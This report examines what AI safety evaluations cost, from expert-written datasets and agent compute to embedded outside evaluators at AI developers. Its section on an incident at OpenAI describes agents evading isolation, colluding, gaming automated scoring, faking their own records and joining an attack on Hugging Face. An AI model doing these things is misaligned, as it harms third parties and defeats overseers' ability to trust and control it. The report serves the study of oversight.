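SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a good example of a specialised test dataset, measures how well a model can help a virologist whose experiment has failed. Each question describes a laboratory problem, often with an image, and the model must identify what went wrong or what to do next. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio built the test.

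SecureBio began by recruiting virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and its recruits averaged nearly six years. The project was hard to explain in an email to a stranger, so the team also talked to dozens of virologists at a conference. In the end, 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work.

Other experts then reviewed and edited each question. The review was double-blind, meaning that writers and reviewers did not know each other's identity. SecureBio also had non-experts try the questions with the help of web searches, and dropped the ones they could answer, since these would test only for knowledge that anyone can look up. These checks eliminated more than a third of the drafts, leaving 322 questions.

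A test also needs human scores, because a model's score is hard to interpret without them. SecureBio asked virologists to answer questions from their own specialities, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test, which would look poor without the experts' scores for comparison. Collecting these scores takes specialist time on top of the time spent writing questions.

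Collecting human scores can take many hours when the tasks are long. METR's RE-Bench tests how well AI systems do research engineering, the practical work of improving AI models. It has seven tasks, each with an eight-hour limit, and METR collected 71 attempts by human experts, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). If every attempt used the full eight hours, the experts worked for 568 hours, or about 81 hours per task. At $100 an hour, that would cost $56,800, in addition to the cost of designing the tasks.

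Finally, the builders keep some or all of the questions secret. Once questions and answers are on the internet, a developer may train a model on them, even by accident, and the model can then score well from memory. Open Philanthropy asks grant applicants to hold back a representative set of questions and compare models' scores on the public and private parts. Many builders skip this step. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a review of 17 tests for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), in which seven had no secret questions.

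### What builders and funders have paid

The clearest published price for a safety dataset is for WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts its cost at more than $200,000, or at least $48 per question. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The team also removed sensitive information and material subject to US export controls, so the questions test knowledge that is close to dangerous but not itself dangerous.

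At $100 an hour, $48 pays for less than half an hour of an expert's time. WMDP was probably cheap because multiple-choice questions about known facts are quick to write, and some of the academics may have worked for free. LAB-Bench, the biology dataset that METR says cost $2.9 million, was more than ten times as expensive.

Few builders of safety datasets publish their costs, so estimates have to rely on datasets that measure general abilities. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI used a contest to build a very hard academic test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors first tried their questions on several leading models, and only questions the models failed could go forward. After more than 70,000 attempts, about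 13,000 questions went to reviewers with graduate degrees. The public dataset contains 2,500 of them.

The prizes come to $200 per published question, but the full cost was higher. At least 1,950 of the published questions won no money, so their writers received only co-author credit on the paper. The prize pool also excludes the reviewers' time. If each of the 13,000 questions needed one 15-minute review, the reviewers would have spent 3,250 hours, worth $325,000 at $100 an hour. A safety dataset could not easily use this method, because inviting the public to submit questions about weapons would spread the knowledge being tested. Humanity's Last Exam banned such questions.

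Checking test tasks can be expensive even when they cover ordinary work. OpenAI's GDPval contains tasks from 44 occupations, and Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* that it cost at least $566,296. They assumed 30 tasks per occupation, five reviews of each task and 109 minutes per review, then multiplied the hours by the average wage in each occupation. The estimate covers only reviewing, at about $429 per task, because they had no figures for the time spent writing the tasks. They rate their confidence in it as low to medium.

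FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI with money from OpenAI. Neither has published the price of the contract. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, flying buttress, used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate a cost of $400,000 to $2 million, assuming pay of $300 to $1,000 per problem and about 1,000 problems. OpenAI commissioned only 300 problems, for which the same method gives roughly $190,000 to $1.1 million. OpenAI may have paid more, because Epoch AI's *Funders* states that the group tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants.

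Epoch AI later added a harder set, Tier 4. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that Epoch AI offered mathematicians $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, so the rewards would total $375,000 if every problem earned one.

| Dataset | What it tests | Items | Cost | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
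| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | 4,157 | Over $200,000 | Disclosed total |
| LAB-Bench | Biology research skills | – | $2.9 million | Total given by METR |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic knowledge | 2,500 public | $500,000 | Disclosed prize pool, without reviewing |
| GDPval | Office and professional work | 1,320 | At least $566,296 | Estimate of reviewing alone |
| FrontierMath, first set | Mathematics | 300 | $190,000 to $1.1 million | Adjusted outside estimate |
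| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research mathematics | 50 | $375,000 | Estimate of rewards alone |

Automation can greatly reduce these costs for some kinds of test. Wan and colleagues had language models write and check work tasks for 43 occupations for less than $1,000, though they acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are better. *MMBench-Live* (2026) describes a system that updates a 6,000-question test of image understanding in one to two hours for about $30, compared with thousands or tens of thousands of dollars by hand. People checked the answers in a sample and found about 96% were correct. Automation is less useful for a test like VCT, whose questions come from practical experience that virologists rarely write down.

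### Cybersecurity tests

Grants give some idea of what it costs to build tests for hacking ability. Open Philanthropy has funded at least five such projects, for a total of $7.4 million. The largest grant, to Stanford University, dates from July 2024 (Good Ventures, *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*). The smallest, to Daniel Kang, one of the outside reviewers of gpt-oss, dates from April 2025 (Good Ventures, *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*).

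| Recipient | Grant | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Maryland | $1,721,079 over two years | Open Philanthropy |
| Straumli | $400,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Daniel Kang | $265,000 over two years | Good Ventures |

These sums are budgets for research projects, which may produce papers and software as well as a dataset, so they are better evidence of how much a funder has to commit than of what the dataset alone costs.

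The hardest cybersecurity tests may need expensive materials. In July 2026 Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

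The purchase would also be ethically difficult. Canal said the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices in the market where EquiStamp would be buying. If EquiStamp kept a flaw secret to protect the test, everyone who used the software would remain exposed. If it reported the flaw, the software's maker could fix it, but the test would lose the secrecy that made it hard. One frontier developer dismissed the problem and suggested its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, which would put other people's systems at risk.

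### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what drives the price. Suppose an expert needs six hours for each drafted question, including checks, and reviewers reject half of the drafts. Each accepted question then takes 12 hours. A dataset of 300 questions takes 3,600 hours, which cost $360,000 at $100 an hour:

300 questions × (6 hours ÷ 0.5 accepted) × $100 = $360,000

These numbers are invented, but real projects suggest how much they could vary. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal skills, needed an average of three hours per question from its 39 legal experts. Three hours per draft instead of six would halve the bill to $180,000. The acceptance rate can matter even more. At VCT's rate of about 64%, the 300 questions would cost about $280,000. About one in five reviewed questions made it into the public part of Humanity's Last Exam, and at that rate the 300 questions would cost $900,000.

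If each of VCT's 500 drafts took six hours, the drafts would have taken 3,000 hours in total and cost $195,000 to $210,000 at the rates Mercor advertises for biologists. This estimate excludes pay for the experts who took the test and the staff who ran the project.

The cost per model depends on how many models the developer can test with the dataset. The $360,000 dataset costs $30,000 per model if it remains useful for 12 models, but $120,000 per model if it lasts for only three.

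### Saturation and leaked questions

Some datasets saturate quickly. The best model once scored 56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while experts with doctorates scored 69.7%. Open Philanthropy notes that o3 later scored 87.7%. Safety datasets have the same problem. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 78% to 86% on WMDP's biology questions for four models that anyone can download.

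Li and colleagues designed the WMDP test dataset so that a low score would suggest a model lacks hazardous knowledge. They caution that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine facts into a working plan.

Questions that replace a saturated set cost more to write because they have to defeat better models. Scientific American describes a weekend in May 2025 when 30 mathematicians met in Berkeley to finish Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia tried what he considered a good doctoral-level problem, and o4-mini solved it within minutes. The group found ten problems that defeated the model. Thirty people working for two days is 60 person-days, or six per successful problem. The $7,500 reward was also at least seven times the pay that the LessWrong commenter had found for earlier problems.

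Marking the answers can also be difficult for experts. SecureBio noticed a few VCT questions on which models' answers consistently differed from the experts' answer key. When models outperform the people who wrote the test, either the model or the key may be wrong, and finding out which requires paying specialists.

Mistakes can survive for years even in carefully reviewed datasets. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The following month Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The foundation Coefficient Giving contributed $70,000 to improve the dataset in 2025, and OpenAI paid for an audit of the data in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 279 questions for VCT, 43 fewer than SecureBio first announced.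 The report also uses a newer test, which focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons.

A leak can make a question useless even if it is still difficult. If half of the 300 questions in the worked example leaked, replacing them would cost another $180,000 at the original price. A leak can go unnoticed, because a model that has memorised the answers can get the same score as one that has become more capable. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the technology company Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a test, companies may be training on it. Cisco built a new internal test for its own security models because existing ones could not measure them well enough.

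Preventing leaks makes the work slower and less convenient. The mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 signed nondisclosure agreements and could discuss their problems only on the messaging app Signal, because the organisers worried that an AI system might scan ordinary email and learn from it.

Epoch AI avoids writing questions and answers by testing models on unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which have no answer key to leak. However, a problem stops being useful once someone publishes a solution, because later models can learn it. Epoch AI reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems by late October 2026. This approach saves money on experts but not on computing, since each model can use up to $300 of computing on a single problem.

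### Who owns a commissioned dataset

A developer that pays for a dataset may also own it and see the answers, which makes the results harder for others to trust. OpenAI owns the 300 FrontierMath problems it commissioned and can see nearly all the solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

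Two safeguards limit what OpenAI can do with this access. Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems, to check OpenAI's scores on answers that no developer had seen. In the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI also described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the material. Outsiders cannot easily verify this promise, but a gap between scores on the withheld problems and the rest would be visible evidence of a problem.

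Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for the work. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role publicly, but the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part.

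A government that pays for a test can keep it away from developers entirely. In 2025 the European Commission opened a €9 million tender for help with assessing AI risks, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). Five of the tender's six parts cover specific kinds of risk, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. In the tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Commission asks for new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. The parts average €1.5 million each, but this also covers workshops and other work.

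The nonprofit FAR.AI leads SecureBio's group, which won the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and EquiStamp is a subcontractor, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). When SecureBio announced the European award, it noted that it had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Keeping a government test private prevents developers from training on its questions, but also from using it to check their own models, so they may have to pay for a similar one.

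Sharing a dataset between developers would spread the cost. In the worked example, one developer that kept the questions to itself and tested three models would pay $120,000 per model. If four developers shared the questions and each tested three models, the cost would fall to $30,000 per model. But each additional company with access to the questions increases the risk of a leak. An independent evaluator can reduce that risk by holding the questions and giving developers only the scores.

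## How much computing do the tests use?

Running one model through a test for AI agents can cost from less than a dollar to about $10,000 in computing. Repeating the test to get a reliable result multiplies the cost. The largest publicly known case, an investigation of misbehaving OpenAI agents in summer 2026, used about $400,000 of computing in six days.

### Why agents cost more than questions

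Developers charge for their models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. They charge more for the tokens a model writes than for the tokens it reads. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* lists Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive model from 2025, at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. At those rates, a 500-token question with a 500-token answer costs 4.5 cents.

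An agent works in steps. It runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, and at each step the model normally processes the whole record of the task so far. Suppose a rollout takes 50 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, 500 of them written by the model. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last:

Reading: 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens, or $38.25

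Writing: 500 × 50 = 25,000 tokens, or $1.88

The rollout costs about $40, nearly 900 times as much as the single question. Doubling the rollout to 100 steps would raise its cost to about $155, almost four times as much. These step counts are invented. Real bills rise less steeply because developers usually discount text that the model has already processed.

The agent's tools can add to the cost. In MLE-Bench, an OpenAI test, agents enter 75 past data-science competitions and get 24 hours for each on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Running all 75 once takes 1,800 GPU-hours, or $2,700 at $1.50 an hour, and the charge for the model's tokens brings the total to roughly $5,500.

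Marking the work can also be expensive. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, and a second model marks the attempts against 8,316 criteria. The agent's tokens cost about $8,000 and the marking $1,320, so a full run costs about $9,500 including hardware. Marking with a more capable model, OpenAI's o1, would cost about $16,600, twice as much as the agent's tokens.

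### What evaluators pay for a run

The best public accounts come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a research project that runs agents on shared software and tracks what they cost. HAL spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts across nine models and nine benchmarks. That averages $1.84 per rollout, or about $490 to test one model on one benchmark, but the cost of individual runs varies greatly.

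| Test | What the agent does | Cost of one run | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | $0.31–$180 | Recorded by HAL |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software faults | $4–$1,600 | Recorded by HAL |
| GAIA | Answers questions using the web and files | $7.80–$2,829 | Recorded by HAL |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 data-science competitions | About $5,500 | Estimate |
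| PaperBench | Reproduces 20 research papers | About $9,500 | Estimate |

Part of the variation comes from the model's price. Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 per million tokens read, so the $40 rollout above would have cost about 27 cents with it. Another part comes from the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls how it works through a task. A $22,000 comparison by the Exgentic project found a 33-fold difference in cost between agent set-ups on identical tasks.

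Paying more does not reliably produce a better score. On a web-browsing test, one combination of model and scaffold completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577, while another completed 42% for $171. On GAIA, one run scored 28.5% for $2,828, while a different agent scored 57.6% for $1,686. A poor scaffold is a particular problem in safety testing because it can make a model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is.

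### Why one run is not enough

A model can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites an agent whose success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. Running every test eight times would raise HAL's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of testing one agent on PaperBench from $9,500 to $76,000. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so spending eight times as much makes an average score less than three times as precise.

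Safety testers often want to know whether a model can *ever* succeed, since an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a dangerous task, a single attempt will probably fail, but eight attempts have a 57% chance of including at least one success.

The length of each attempt matters too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave frontier models larger computing budgets on seven benchmarks, and performance improved on all of them. On cybersecurity tests, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the models did meaningfully better than with the budgets developers and researchers typically use. The gains were much smaller on a health benchmark and two software engineering ones. An evaluator that saves money by stopping attempts early could therefore underestimate how well a model can hack.

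However, more computing does not always improve results. HAL found that setting models to reason for longer reduced accuracy in most of its runs. An evaluator can guard against using too little or too much computing by testing a model with several amounts and checking whether its score is still rising at the largest, but this requires more runs.

### Prices fall, but bills do not

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025. They combined token prices with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks. Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of three to 18 each year, because the models were larger and wrote out more reasoning before answering. The overall cost of running a benchmark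 stayed flat or rose.

External testers mostly examine new frontier models, so they benefit little from the falling prices. If a test costs $1,000 with this year's best model, then on these trends a cheaper model could get the same score next year for $100 to $200, but testing next year's best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000. Growth at the upper end of that range is unlikely to last for many years. The study's benchmarks covered science questions, mathematics and programming rather than safety.

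Later in 2026, token prices continued to fall while evaluators ran much bigger tests. One index of token prices fell from more than $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents in early September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test of whether models can speed up AI research. METR allowed spending of up to $10,000 per run on a single task for each of six models. One run of each could cost $60,000, more than HAL's entire comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks.

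A theft at METR also indicates how much computing evaluators use. METR (2026) disclosed that an attacker stole one of its access keys and used about $600,000 of free credits over three weeks. METR failed to notice partly because its own tests regularly use large volumes of tokens and produce odd error messages.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together on ways to trick the automatic scoring. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

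OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free API credits, and the investigators estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

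The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, starting on the evening of 29 July. They received about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. They returned on 5 and 6 August, and a check of randomly chosen messages suggested that these transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the share at roughly 30%.

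OpenAI then invited the investigators back for 15 and 16 August and provided a much fuller set of transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact actions that had produced them. They published their findings on 26 August.

According to *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026), the transcripts contained about as much text as 10,000 novels. At eight hours per novel, reading them once would take a person 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. At $100 an hour, that would cost $8 million. The investigators considered a manual investigation "completely infeasible" in the time they had, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

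The cost depended on the number of searches as well as the amount of text. The investigators searched the transcripts 12 times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or considering whether to alert them. Each search ran all the text through the model again. Other agents followed up the results, traced messages to their senders and worked out when each action had happened. So that the work could be done in a few days, OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third.

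The $400,000 comes to about $300 per transcript, or $22,000 a day for each investigator. OpenAI's own researchers use about $600 of tokens a day on average, and some use more than $7,000, according to ITPro. Computing probably cost much more than the investigators' time. Even if all three had worked full time for the four weeks from their first visit to publication, their 480 hours would have cost $120,000 at $250 an hour. In Ofcom's red-teaming example, by contrast, labour was the main expense and computing a minor one.

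The analysis agents were unreliable despite the money spent on them. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that some agents had faked parts of their own records. A later search led to at least 96 cases. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

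Human attention was scarcer than computing. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the output from several searches. Another week for the three investigators might have helped more than another $100,000 of credits. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, reported the researchers' warning that relying on AI could weaken the investigation. In TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was harsher, describing "unproven and currently flawed tools" that supplemented "completely inadequate human time".

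GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the incident, making up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time but thinks future models may attempt it, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Repeating the analysis with another company's model would be a useful check, but it could double the computing bill and would mean sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor. Investigators could avoid sharing the records by running an open-weight model on OpenAI's own computers.

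OpenAI set limits on the investigation that more computing could not have removed. It confined the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded how well its safeguards worked and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident. OpenAI also supplied the credits, which creates a possible conflict of interest.

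### Making tests smaller

Evaluators can drop most of the questions from a fixed set if they only want to know which model is best. HELM, a large collection of tests that Stanford University released in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Researchers later found they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another team reduced MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. This works because most questions do little to separate the models. Nearly all models get the easy ones right, for example.

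Agent tests can be shortened much less. The best method so far keeps only tasks of medium difficulty, which earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. It cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while preserving the agents' ranking, which would reduce HAL's $40,000 to between $11,000 and $20,000. Each remaining task still needs a long rollout, and the results still vary from one attempt to the next. No general method exists for shortening tests like MLE-Bench, in which the agent has to train its own models.

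A test that ranks models correctly can still be too small to find a rare but dangerous failure. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 rollouts. An evaluator needs about 3,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and that chance falls quickly with fewer rollouts.

| Reduction in test size | Rollouts | Chance of seeing the failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 95% |
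| 2 times | 1,500 | 78% |
| 3.5 times | 857 | 58% |
| 100 times | 30 | 3% |

Running 3,000 rollouts would cost about $5,500 at HAL's average price, or $1.2 million at the $400 in agent tokens needed for each PaperBench paper. The calculation also assumes that the failure is equally likely in every rollout, but real failures may depend on particular conditions.

The Hugging Face incident illustrates two such conditions. Many of the agents started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. An honest agent can't pass an impossible task, so a filter that keeps only tasks of medium difficulty would tend to remove the tasks that led to the cheating. The agents also needed each other. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands at once, some with budgets that let them run for days.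 A small test that used little computing would have given them fewer partners and less time.

A better way to save money on safety tests may be to start with a rough search and test more thoroughly where something looks wrong. Flash-HELM, a version of HELM that uses less computing, takes this approach to rankings by giving every model a rough test and only the leading ones a thorough test. In the Hugging Face investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol rated each suspicious passage from one to five for importance, and analysis agents followed up the highest-rated ones. They also examined random samples, which gave them some chance of finding what the ratings had missed.

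### Sharing the results

Several organisations often pay to run the same test on the same model. A developer runs it before release, an academic group repeats part of it, and an auditor runs it again. Most publish only a score, so nobody else can reuse the underlying work. The EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on evaluation methods, has created Every Eval Ever, a common format for results, and software that converts records from popular testing tools into it. Dozens of contributors have added results to its public collection.

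If two groups shared one $9,500 PaperBench run, each would save $4,750. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that using each expensive result twice would save more money overall than all methods of shrinking tests combined. That is a guess, but sharing does have the advantage of keeping all the rollouts, unlike shrinking.

Full logs are also more useful for safety than scores, because researchers can search them later for failures that nobody was looking for when the tests ran. HAL found by reading its logs that information from one test had leaked into a scaffold, which it withdrew in December 2025. Searching logs is not free, as the Hugging Face investigation showed, but it avoids the cost of running the agents again.

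Shared logs help least with a model that is about to be released, because no earlier results for it exist. Developers may also refuse to publish them. OpenAI allowed the Hugging Face investigators to print only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report contained more than 100. Logs from a secret test usually contain the questions, so publishing them would leak the test.

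## What does it cost a developer to let outsiders in?

A developer that lets outsiders in spends staff time on them and gives up some control over its secrets and reputation. No developer has published what it spends. An illustrative calculation puts the staff time at roughly $200,000 to $800,000 for six evaluators working inside a company for four months. The risk of a leak is much harder to estimate in dollars, and developers restrict what outsiders can see and publish largely because of it.

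### Staff time, rooms and devices

Embedded assessments provide the best evidence of what outside access demands of a developer, because they require more than other kinds of testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the background checks, company devices, supervised workspaces and escorts that a developer may have to provide. These arrangements take up the time of engineers, security staff, lawyers and managers for as long as the outsiders stay. Banks already make similar arrangements when the European Central Bank inspects them on site. They must supply a lockable room, a workstation for each inspector and read-only access to the relevant systems.

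OpenAI tried such an arrangement from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. According to the news outlet CNA, both researchers were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". At the end OpenAI received a 61-page internal report.

Even a small visit like this takes a lot of staff time. The pilot covered 16 working days. If one employee escorted both researchers for eight hours a day, escorting alone would take 128 hours, which would cost $25,600 at an invented staff rate of $200 an hour. Engineers would also have to set up access and answer questions, and somebody would have to check the 61 pages for mistakes and secrets.

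OpenAI's next assessment is much bigger. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, is due to place six people inside the company for four months. If all six work full time, they will work about 3,840 hours. At the same invented rate of $200 an hour, OpenAI's staff time would cost $192,000 if its staff spent one hour for every four of Apollo's, and $768,000 if they spent one for every one. Senior AI researchers may cost far more than that, and working with evaluators takes them away from building models.

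Some of this spending replaces other costs. Charnock and colleagues point out that much of the setup resembles what a company does for any new employee, and that a developer may be able to reuse the findings in reports it has to make anyway. An assessment can also pay for itself if it prevents an accident. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had slowed its model development and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

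Keeping evaluators off-site also burdens the developer. A remote evaluator testing a company's internal safeguards needs either a connection to the real systems, which attackers might exploit, or a copy of them. Engineers have to build the copy and update it whenever the original changes. Charnock and colleagues think that for this kind of test, remote work could be more trouble for the developer than a visit.

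Legal work comes first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. On 9 October, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it was still finalising contracts. It announced signed agreements on 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's promise. Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard contract templates would shorten this stage, and that a single liaison at the developer could coordinate the visit.

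### What the agreements allow

OpenAI's November agreements are with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors may get access to resources including model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with its researchers. Each organisation gets only what OpenAI considers necessary for its task.

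Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. It can study relevant code, data and training records, and question intermediate versions of a model. However, its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unflattering.

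METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access, and OpenAI also intends to have it assess the company's monitoring. Transluce is to look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is to monitor training runs, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment. If so, part of the cost of hosting Goodfire is ordinary research spending.

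In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Customer data, legally privileged documents and details of model architecture remain off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

| | Pilot at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
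|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Two | Six | Six |
| Length | Three weeks | Four months | Ongoing |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Staff OpenAI has approved | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| Publication | A broad summary | Two reports | METR's own assessments, with no company veto |
| Redactions | Evaluators could not disclose them independently | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | METR can challenge them publicly |

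Anthropic does not offer these terms to every evaluator and is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the third. SecureBio has first-tier access and is checking the part of an Anthropic risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Tiers let a developer limit its risk with an unfamiliar evaluator, but each new evaluator then starts with the least independent kind of review.

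### The fear of leaks

Developers worry that evaluators' staff could carry information to rivals. An outsider in the office may learn how a company trains its models, or pick up how its engineers approach a problem, which a confidentiality agreement can't make them forget. Outsiders can also overhear conversations unrelated to their assessment.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes two precautions that developers and evaluators were discussing in October 2026. Company employees would watch embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one developer could not work at another at the same time. METR has since reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the second rule evidently does not stop an organisation from working with two companies. If the rule applied to individuals, an organisation would need 12 people instead of six to staff two six-person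 teams at once.

A waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor would offer further protection. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners have to wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under strict rules of this kind could be less of a risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. But such a rule would make the job less attractive to people with the right skills, and their employers might have to pay them more.

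Information can also leak through an evaluator's own computers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, someone stole an access key and free credits, but the key worked only with public models. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. During the same period, METR accidentally left open a route to unpublished test results, including some from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered it or seen any private data.

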